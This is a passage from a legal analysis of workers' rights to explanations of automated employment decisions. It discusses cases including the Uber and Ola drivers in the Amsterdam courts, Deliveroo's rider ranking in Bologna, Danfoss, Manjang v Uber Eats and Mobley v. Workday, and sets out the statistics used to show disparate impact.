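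The central question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency or a supplier of software. The statute covers businesses that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor that only ran each employer's own formula on that employer's applications could fairly argue that it does neither. Its argument is weaker if it adds data from elsewhere or rates people using what it learned from millions of other careers. In 2024 the federal consumer finance agency issued guidance favourable to workers, saying that algorithmic scores for employment could count as consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

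If the plaintiffs are right, applicants would gain a valuable chance to correct a mistake before the employer makes a final decision, but less evidence of why they were rejected. The notice an employer sends after a rejection must state that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA took almost exactly this position, and the CJEU rejected it. The act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what an agency must disclose when a person asks for her file. An applicant could argue that she should still receive the score from the employer, as part of the report it used.

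A victory for Kistler would not help Nina, because the act excludes reports that contain only information about a company's own dealings with the person, and her employer scored her from its own records.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious American law on this subject. It would have required a company that used AI to make an adverse decision about someone's job to state the principal reasons, how far the system contributed and what data it used. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law requires companies to give a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and to keep records for three years. It also lets people correct data and request human review. Only the state's attorney general can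 enforce the law, so a worker could not sue a company for failing to provide a description, but could use one as evidence in a discrimination suit. Because Colorado has repeatedly changed these rules, anyone relying on them should check the text in force.

California has two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations give workers at larger companies a right to ask how automated technology was used in a significant decision about them, such as hiring or dismissal. The answer must explain the logic well enough for the worker to understand how the system processed her data, and describe how the company used the output. Companies can withhold trade secrets and, unlike under the Austrian procedure, don't have to give them to a judge when they do. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

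The California right also does not apply if a human involved in the decision had the authority to change it, knew how to interpret the output, and reviewed that output along with other relevant information. This test is more precise than Article 22's, and Nina could apply it to her manager fairly easily. He approved thirty dismissals in a morning without opening the files, so he did not review any other relevant information. As in Colorado, however, she would have to leave enforcement to public officials.

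The other set of rules comes from the state's civil rights regulator and has applied since October 2025. It gives workers no right to an explanation, but it requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the inputs and results of decisions. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep personnel records for only one year, or until the end of the case once someone has filed a discrimination charge. Four years of records could be more useful to Nina's expert than a written explanation, because rerunning the decision requires Nina's data as it was on the day the decision was made. The rule refers to data, though, and if an employer kept every entry but let its vendor overwrite the model, the expert would have no model to rerun.

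## The Uber and Ola drivers: a fraud score and a human who signed it off

If Nina uses the GDPR to ask for the logic behind her score, her employer can reply that a manager, not the software, made the decision. Uber gave that reply when drivers asked why it had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Two Dutch courts heard much the same account of how Uber's staff reviewed the flags. The first accepted it in 2021, but the second rejected it in 2023 because Uber had described the review without showing that it was real.

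### British drivers in a Dutch court

Uber can deactivate a driver's account, which stops them from working through its app. In October 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) went to court in Amsterdam for three deactivated drivers from Britain, and another group represented a fourth from Lisbon. Uber had accused one driver of irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate its app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Other drivers sued Uber and its Indian-owned competitor Ola to get their own data. According to ADCU, the drivers all sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands.

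The drivers also avoided an argument about employment status by relying on data protection law, because the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, whatever their contract. In Britain, only employees can claim unfair dismissal, and the UK Supreme Court had recognised Uber drivers as "workers", who have fewer rights. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat Uber drivers as a group as employees (Eurofound, 2026).

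### Two judgments in 2021

In a separate case, five British drivers and one Dutch driver initially won because Uber did not appear in court. The judgment of 24 February 2021, quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), declared that Uber had deactivated them by software alone. The court annulled the decisions and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. According to the privacy association IAPP, Uber said it had not known about the case and called the ruling "automatic and not considered". That description is fair, because a Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. The ruling is therefore hardly evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

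Uber did defend itself in the four drivers' case, saying that its software only looked for signs of possible fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, a specialised team then investigated each sign, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. On 11 March the district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the software's logic.

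*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) notes that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account. The finding therefore rested more on the drivers' lack of challenge than on evidence about the reviewers' work.

According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court still ordered Uber to give two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decisions, because the company had never told those two what they were accused of.

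### The appeal court asks for proof

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how the court began with Uber's own documents. In its privacy statement, Uber said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent. Uber had also explained that its software could detect, for example, a driver who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time. The judges regarded this as profiling, because the software used drivers' data to assess their reliability and behaviour. The deactivation messages mentioned no specific conduct.

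Uber answered that its fraud software, which applied dozens of rules, was only the first step, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. If the reviewers followed those protocols, the drivers had much more protection than Nina, whose manager approved thirty names in a morning.

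But Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws mostly on the drivers' side, reports that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the result, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber also gave no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision.

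The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court therefore found it plausible enough that a human had intervened.

The judges found that Uber had not provided enough evidence of a real review, and treated the decisions as fully automated. They did not find that nobody in Kraków had opened the files. Zwenneblog (2023) asks whether this partly reversed the burden of proof, since a Dutch claimant normally has to prove the facts a claim depends on. A milder reading is that the burden stayed with the drivers, but Uber had to support its denial with facts that only it possessed. Either way, the result is good for workers, who can't see what a reviewer did. American law requires less of an employer at this stage. Under *Burdine*, testimony that two reviewers had studied the evidence and concluded that the driver was cheating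 would probably be enough.

Uber said afterwards that the court had failed to recognise its robust processes. It also stressed that the rulings concerned a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### What would have proved a real review?

Under European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The gaps the appeal court identified suggest which records a company should keep, though the court did not turn the guidelines into a checklist.

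Uber could have named the reviewers, described their training and produced the protocols. Case notes would have been better evidence, because they could show that a reviewer had looked at a driver's trips and considered an innocent explanation. A log of how long each file was open would also help. If a file was open for only ten seconds, it would be hard to believe that anyone had analysed facts beyond the flag, although a longer time would not prove careful thought.

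As with Nina's manager, the record of how often the reviewers overruled the software may be the most useful evidence. Suppose the software flagged 1,000 drivers and the team cleared 150. That would show that the reviewers sometimes rejected flags, but not that they reviewed any particular driver's case carefully. If they cleared nobody, either the software was extremely accurate or the reviewers were approving its flags without proper checks. A company could find out which by adding files of drivers it knew to be innocent to the cases under review.

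Requiring two reviewers to agree protects drivers more if the reviewers work independently. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 30% of false flags. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and always agrees, the figure stays at 30%. Uber's description does not show which of these was closer to its practice.

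An interview is weaker evidence than the court's treatment of the fourth driver implies. It proves that a human spoke to the driver, but that person may have had no power to change the result. It is still valuable because a driver can supply facts the software never received, such as that the passenger asked for the cancellation.

Because of the interview, the fourth driver also had no right to an explanation of the software's logic. The court held that this right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He argues that the text of the GDPR could support a wider right, which the Austrian data protection authority had granted in 2020. His objection is persuasive, because a conscientious reviewer may still start from an incorrect fraud flag. Article 86 of the AI Act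 now partly meets his objection for the systems it covers.

### Fraud scores, ratings and deductions

The 2021 rulings had already given other drivers some information. Ola's software fined drivers, without human involvement, for rides it classified as invalid. The district court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind these deductions and their role in them, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct. Uber had to disclose the ratings drivers received for individual trips, without identifying the passengers.

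Ola objected that the drivers were abusing their rights by collecting data for their union's benefit. The court rejected this objection, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports. The ruling matters to anyone who wants data to prepare a different claim.

But in 2021 the judges thought most of the companies' other systems did not affect drivers significantly enough to trigger the right to an explanation. The drivers did much better on appeal. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain its fraud probability score, an estimate of how likely a driver was to be cheating, and its profiles of drivers' earnings. Ola used both to allocate work, so a false suspicion could reduce a driver's income even without a dismissal. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and allocate rides. The court reasoned that one fare may matter little, but the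 system prices every trip and so determines what a driver can earn. Drivers were also entitled to the internal profiles and performance tags the companies kept about them.

For the deactivated drivers, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, the court added that an explanation must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

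Aggregate weights alone would not do that. If Uber told a driver that cancellations generally counted for more than detours, he still would not know whether his own cancellations had triggered the flag. Because the fraud program worked by rules, a better answer would name each rule that flagged him, the trips that broke it and the limit he exceeded. The court also ordered Uber to provide the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let drivers check its accuracy. The CJEU's later Austrian ruling also favours a specific answer, because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

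### Trade secrets and cheats

Both companies said that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The second point has some merit. If Uber announced that its software flags anyone who cancels six rides in an hour, a dishonest driver could cancel only five.

Dutch law lets a company refuse a request for data when refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The appeal court held that refusing to disclose anything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give a partial explanation and still protect their secrets. The barrister Jacob Turner, who advised the drivers' lawyer, explains in a note for Fountain Court that the judges weighed secrecy against the harm of dismissing and disciplining people without explanation.

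This seems right, although it doesn't settle how much a company may hold back. Telling a driver which of his trips looked suspicious, and why, reveals far less than publishing every rule and limit. Those details would still help a cheat a little, but an honest driver needs them to answer the accusation.

### €4,000 a day

Six months later, two of the drivers were back in court because Uber had still not explained their deactivations. On 5 October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, equivalent to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and would owe another €4,000 for each further day of delay.

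Uber had given the drivers more information about its human review, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors the software had used, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber again cited security and trade secrets and argued that humans had made the decisions, a claim the appeal court had already rejected. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. Uber maintained that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts.

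Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court found Uber had adequately explained its decision to deactivate a third driver. This weakens any claim that Uber's fraud checks can't survive disclosure.

The judge refused to cap the penalty because she thought an open-ended one could push Uber to comply. But €4,000 a day comes to €1.46 million a year, which a company of Uber's size could afford if it valued its secrets highly enough. The penalty also doesn't prove that the flags were wrong. A company may withhold its reasons because the accusation is weak or because it doesn't want cheats to learn an accurate method.

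### Did the drivers find out why?

At least one driver received an adequate explanation, and Uber had told the interviewed driver from the start what conduct it objected to. In October 2023, about three years after they sued, the other two still did not know why the software had flagged them. No later ruling appears to show whether they found out.

None of the four drivers obtained a finding that Uber's accusation was false. Their appeal, which Uber contested, concerned their rights to information and human review, so the judges did not have to decide whether anyone had committed fraud. The four won an order for information. Reinstatement was ordered for six drivers in a case that Uber never defended.

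A driver who gets a full answer could use it to contest the flag. If Uber named the cancelled trips, he could look for messages showing that passengers had asked him to cancel. He would then have to persuade Uber or bring another case. The litigation still helped drivers by establishing that Uber could not avoid explaining its software just by saying that two people had agreed with it.

### A large fine and new lawsuits

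In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

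That finding is stronger than the appeal court's, but it covers different decisions. The French summary does not mention permanent deactivations for fraud, which the four drivers were challenging, so it is weak evidence that Uber's account of those deactivations was false.

Uber says it will appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether a human made the decisions. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

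The foundation WIE International has brought a separate collective action over pay and ride allocation for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. It argues that Uber's software unlawfully makes these decisions without human involvement. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites provisional estimates that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. These suggest that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In Britain the figures were 66.7% and £5,337.

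Drivers obtained the trip records behind these estimates by requesting their own data. Even if Uber doesn't disclose its formula, the records can show that a driver's earnings fell. To prove that the software caused the fall, the foundation will also have to separate the software's effect from other changes, such as fewer passengers or more drivers competing for the same rides.

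## Danfoss and Deliveroo: when the employer cannot explain its own system

The Uber drivers can show from their records that their earnings fell, but not what in the software caused the fall. Women at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss had much the same problem in the 1980s, with no software involved. They could see that men earned more on average, but not how the company set anyone's pay. European judges made Danfoss prove that its system did not discriminate. Lawyers have since applied the idea to scoring systems. It could help workers who can't get access to a model, because an employer that has the burden of proof loses if it can't explain its own system.

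### The unexplained pay gap at Danfoss

Danfoss paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their total pay but not how much each criterion had contributed. A woman who earned less than a male colleague couldn't tell whether he had more training or a manager who awarded larger supplements.

Her union first brought a claim for two women and lost, because its figures covered too few employees. It brought a second claim using the pay of 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average. A Danish arbitration board then asked the European Court of Justice (1989), now the CJEU, which side had to prove what.

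The judges reasoned that the women could prove only a difference in average pay, since Danfoss alone knew how it applied its criteria. If that difference did not shift the burden of proof, the women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. The Court therefore held that an employer must prove it does not discriminate if its pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less than men on average. In practice, this forces the employer to explain how it sets pay.

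The 6.85% gap did not prove that Danfoss had discriminated. It determined who would lose if the gap remained unexplained.

Naming the criteria would not have been enough for Danfoss either. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work and women systematically scored lower, the judges thought the company must have misapplied it, because they found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours or in different places, Danfoss could defend it by showing that such willingness mattered for the employee's particular tasks. The company did not have to specifically justify rewarding length of service. In *Cadman*, the European Court of Justice (2006) confirmed this as the general rule, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in that job.

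EU legislation now applies a similar burden shift to discrimination based on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The worker must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. This duty is much heavier than the American one in *Burdine*, where the employer need not prove its reason.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to write into national law by June 2026, goes further on pay. An employer that breaches certain transparency duties must disprove pay discrimination, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. The employer's secrecy can therefore shift the burden of proof even without a pay gap like the one at Danfoss. The rule does not cover dismissal.

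### When an applicant meets silence

Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company. It rejected her both times without an interview and told her nothing about who got the job. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, but had no figures like those at Danfoss.

In 2012 the CJEU held that Meister had no right to information about the successful candidate, but that the company's refusal to provide it could support an inference of discrimination, as XpertHR's *EU law does not require employers to disclose details of successful candidate* summarises. The national court had to consider the refusal together with the other facts, including that her qualifications matched the advertisement.

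Meister still lost in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the company's silence did not justify a presumption of discrimination in her case. An applicant rejected by software can expect similar difficulty if she knows only that she was qualified and that the employer won't explain its decision.

### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Three Italian unions sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in 2019 over the ranking that determined when its riders could book work. According to the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), riders booked sessions every Monday for the following week, and those with the best statistics chose first. One rider, Antonio Prisco, had been in all three booking groups and estimated how many hours he could book in each.

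| Booking opened at | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Best 15% | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Everyone else | 1 or 2 |

Two measures, reliability and participation, determined a rider's group. Reliability fell if the rider booked a session but didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available at peak times, between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Deliveroo said "Frank", the name commentators often use for this ranking, was a separate program for assigning orders.

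Deliveroo maintained that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their statistics. But it had told riders on its website that if they cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, the day would count among the 14 used to calculate their statistics and could lower those statistics. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's witness first denied any effect, then conceded that a late cancellation might occasionally lower the participation figure.

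Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated riders' rankings. The judge, Chiara Zompì, held that Deliveroo had to prove how the calculation worked because it was the party with ready access to the evidence. On the evidence she had, she found that late cancellations could harm a rider's ranking.

### A finding without the code

Zompì didn't need the formula for her main reasoning. A rider who joins a strike doesn't work her booked session. If she fails to log in, her reliability falls, and she may have to book later and find less work. Deliveroo had effectively admitted that missed sessions lowered reliability, and witnesses for both sides agreed that riders in a better group had a better choice of sessions.

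Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and refuse every order. But the app accepted logins only from inside the delivery zone, so she would have had to go there to strike. Cancelling her shift a day early would have protected her ranking, but it would also have let the company replace her, making the strike pointless.

The system ignored strikes and illness because Deliveroo did not record why a rider had missed a session. The company presented this as neutral, since the software treated everyone alike. Zompì saw it as the source of the discrimination, because the software treated a rider who was on strike or caring for a sick child like one who had not bothered to come.

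Deliveroo's witness had also revealed two exceptions. When an accident prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts, or when the platform crashed, staff corrected the rider's statistics with a program that could simulate participation. The company could therefore take account of reasons when it wanted to, and Zompì concluded that ignoring all the others was a "conscious choice". This evidence came from questioning a witness about office procedures and might not have appeared in the ranking code.

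The judge found indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Italian courts count union activity as a "personal conviction", which the law protects. Deliveroo then had to show that the rule served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it did little more than insist that the riders were self-employed. The judge awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. She could not order the company to stop using the ranking because Deliveroo had dropped it that November.

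### What the Bologna ruling established

Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, reports the commentator Gabriele Fava's complaint that the judge condemned Deliveroo for the harm its system might do without identifying anyone it had harmed. She answers that European discrimination law doesn't require an identifiable victim. That is correct, and a union official had testified that riders were reluctant to strike because of the ranking. But Fava's complaint points to a limit of the ruling. Because nobody established how many riders had lost work or how much, the ruling would do little to help a rider prove that a particular strike had cost her income in a given week.

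Fernández Sánchez also connects the ruling to Danfoss, arguing that a lack of transparency counts as evidence and that a secret algorithm therefore can't defeat a discrimination claim. This is a reasonable reading of European law, but the Bologna order does not cite Danfoss, and the formula's secrecy mattered only to the dispute about late cancellations. The order is better authority for reasoning from a system's known rules than for holding an employer's ignorance or secrecy against it.

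Some Italian scholars thought the "conscious choice" made this direct discrimination, which an employer can justify only in very limited circumstances. Another scholar, Maria Vittoria Ballestrero, replied that nobody had proved Deliveroo designed the rule to punish strikers. She has the better argument, because the two exceptions show that the company knew it could consider reasons, not that it wanted to penalise strikes in particular. In November 2023, a court in Palermo considered the delivery company Glovo's ranking of riders and reached a conclusion similar to the Bologna court's.

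### Manjang v Uber Eats

British law offers some support for the same approach. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, though nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that workers claiming indirect discrimination must show that a rule disadvantages their group and disadvantaged them personally, but don't have to explain why it disadvantages the group.

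But British judges don't automatically hold silence against an employer. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a Black postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses any of the people who had rejected him. The Supreme Court held that he had to prove facts suggesting discrimination before the burden of proof shifted to Royal Mail, and that the tribunal was entitled not to infer such facts from the witnesses' absence.

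Pa Edrissa Manjang's case could have tested how these principles apply to software. Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. He regularly had to submit a selfie through its app, and either software or human reviewers compared it with his profile photograph. In April 2021 Uber removed him from the app. It first told him that he had shared his account, then that he had failed a facial recognition check, and then that there had been "continued mismatches". He asked for a human to look at his photographs and said that the algorithm was racist.

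After Manjang sued, Uber gave a different explanation, which the Employment Tribunals' ruling in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out. Uber said that he had chosen the software check 36 times and passed every time. Human reviewers had rejected one selfie in December 2020, probably by mistake because it was dark. Uber had removed him after that rejection and some unusual login attempts, and its staff had then sent him the wrong explanations. It had restored his account that September without telling him.

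Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim without a full hearing, arguing that the software failure it was based on never happened. Judge Frazer refused. She called Uber's log of Manjang's checks "only one piece of the puzzle", since she had no documents about the unusual logins and no written procedures. She thought a fair decision would need full disclosure. She also let Manjang argue in the alternative that the human checks were biased, because he had learned about those checks only from Uber's defence.

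The judge's ruling prevented Uber from using its own earlier wrong explanations to end the case. It would be unfair to throw out a worker's claim for relying on the reason an employer gave if the employer later changed that reason. The judge did not shift the burden of proof or decide whether anyone had discriminated.

The judge confirmed her refusal in *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), and the tribunal listed a 17-day hearing for November 2024. The parties settled in March 2024, so no tribunal tested whether the software was biased, according to the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). Few dismissed workers have the backing of organisations like the equality regulator and the drivers' union ADCU, which paid for this case according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

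### An American proposal

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) proposes a similar rule for disparate impact claims in the United States. The paper takes the form of a judgment by an imaginary court in a city of animals, where the police department hires with a model that predicts job performance from thousands of facts about each applicant. The department removed species from the data, but the model still strongly favours carnivores, and nobody can explain why. The paper illustrates the problem with four serving officers.

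| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The two officers who scored 100 have an average performance of 100, and the two who scored 150 average 150. The correlation between score and performance is about 0.45, which would be respectable for a hiring test. But both herbivores have one score and both carnivores have the other, so the model may only be detecting an applicant's diet. With a cut-off of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

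An employer may not reject herbivores just because they perform worse on average, and Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that it shouldn't be able to do so through a model either. Once the applicants have shown a disparate impact, the employer would have to show that its scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. For example, it could identify the most heavily weighted facts and show why they matter to the job. Running speed is easy to connect with catching suspects, while an applicant's favourite pop song is harder to connect with the job, though the employer might produce evidence that fast music motivates officers to exercise.

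Under this rule, which remains a proposal, an employer could keep its model secret but could not then rely on the model's accuracy as a defence. Grimmelmann and Westreich knowingly departed from federal guidelines that allowed an employer to validate a test through statistical correlation alone. They found a precedent in 1997 guidance in which a banking regulator asked for an "understandable relationship" between a fact about an applicant and creditworthiness.

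### Would it punish good models?

A complex model may predict performance well without anyone being able to say why. If employers had to abandon such models, they might return to managers' impressions, which could be less accurate. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a causal explanation. The objection is weaker where a readable model predicts nearly as well, as in the credit and diabetes tests described earlier.

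Statistics could answer part of the objection. In the example, the model doesn't distinguish Amy from Charles, although Charles performs three times as well. If it had scored Amy 60 and Charles 140, it would clearly have measured something besides diet. An employer could check whether scores track performance within each group without explaining any feature. Grimmelmann and Westreich prefer a causal explanation but say they would not absolutely require one, which leaves some room for this check. It would not prove that every feature was fair, since a model can predict well within each group and still underrate one group.

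The demand for an explanation could also encourage employers to invent one. The pop song example shows how easily a clever lawyer could do so. Grimmelmann and Westreich guard against this by asking for evidence that the supposed connection is real, such as a study of music and exercise. The burden of proof also helps, because an employer that bears it loses if the judge finds its story merely plausible.

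### A worker dismissed alone

The rule in Danfoss and the American proposal both depend on a difference between groups. The Danish union lost when its figures covered too few employees, and Grimmelmann and Westreich would leave an employer "in the clear" if its model has no disparate impact. Neither would help someone whose strange score resulted from a typing error.

The Bologna reasoning could help a single claimant who knows the rule that hurt her. Suppose Nina worked in Italy and her illness was serious enough to count as a disability. Her employer flags anyone who logs fewer than 400 hours, whatever the reason, so it will always flag a full-time worker who takes four weeks' sick leave. Nina could show this with arithmetic, without seeing the code or her colleagues' figures. She would still have to show that the rule puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, which is plausible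 because they are more likely to need long absences. The company would then have to justify ignoring the reason for an absence.

If she had only a score of 46 from a language model and knew of no such rule, she would be closer to Meister's position. She could collect smaller pieces of evidence, such as a good record, a refusal to tell her anything, or changing reasons like those Manjang was given. A data request might not supply the missing evidence. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which supported Manjang, said in a statement published by ADCU that a data request had failed to reveal why Uber dismissed Manjang.

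An ordinary unfair dismissal claim may serve her better in countries that allow one, such as Britain and Germany, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone else has suffered. An employer that can't explain a 46 would struggle to prove its reason for dismissing her or the facts behind that reason. She would have no such claim in most American states.

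## Mobley v. Workday: proving harm without an explanation

American workers who can't get an explanation from an employer or its software supplier can still sue over disparate impact. They have to show that a practice harmed a protected group, but not why. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco, is the most prominent such case about screening software. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that the software discriminates, and much of the dispute is about who has the data that could settle the question.

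Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 over software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which his lawyers say could have revealed his race. Workday says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

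Mobley's hundred rejections prove little by themselves, though they look suspicious. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with those odds for every job would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Among a million people who each applied for 100 jobs, about 370 would be rejected every time by chance. Real odds vary from job to job, but Mobley still needs evidence about other applicants.

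### The supplier as an agent

Federal discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and Mobley had not applied to work for Workday. His lawyers first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But in July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of advancing some applicants and rejecting others. She did not allow the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

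The judge compared Workday's product with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet is not liable. Workday's software allegedly does more, recommending some applicants over others by criteria the employer did not choose.

Under this theory, applicants don't have to sue a hundred employers separately, each over one rejection. It also makes it harder for a supplier and an employer to pass responsibility back and forth, as SCHUFA and the German banks could. But it raises the same argument Uber made about its fraud flags, that a human made the decision. Lin has so far answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's software took part.

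### Counting instead of asking

Under the age discrimination statute, the plaintiffs must first show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They can do this without examining how the software works if someone can count how many older and younger applicants it screened and how many of each passed.

Suppose 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones go through a scoring system. It advances 100 of the older group and 150 of the younger, or 10% and 15%. The selection ratio compares the two rates:

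selection ratio = 10% / 15% ≈ 0.67

Federal agencies' 1978 guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb and doesn't account for how many people applied.

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. If age made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's rate would be 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%. The standard error of the gap between two groups of this size is:

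√[0.125 × 0.875 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.0148

The actual gap is 0.05, about 3.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about seven times in 10,000. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation, so this result would probably be enough.

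The two tests can give different results. If 10 of 100 people in one group advanced and 15 of 100 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. With a million people in each group, the difference between rates of 12.4% and 12.5% would be statistically significant, even though the ratio is 0.99. A supplier as large as Workday could easily have gaps that are statistically significant but too small to matter, so a judge needs to see both figures.

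### One question for everyone over 40

In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, did not recommend hiring them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

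One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" label could belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the final decision. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" label also counts.

The judge reasoned that everyone in the group shares the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. At this stage she asked only whether the allegations were plausible, and her order mainly meant that potential members would be notified. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. She replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is not a reason to keep people from hearing about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

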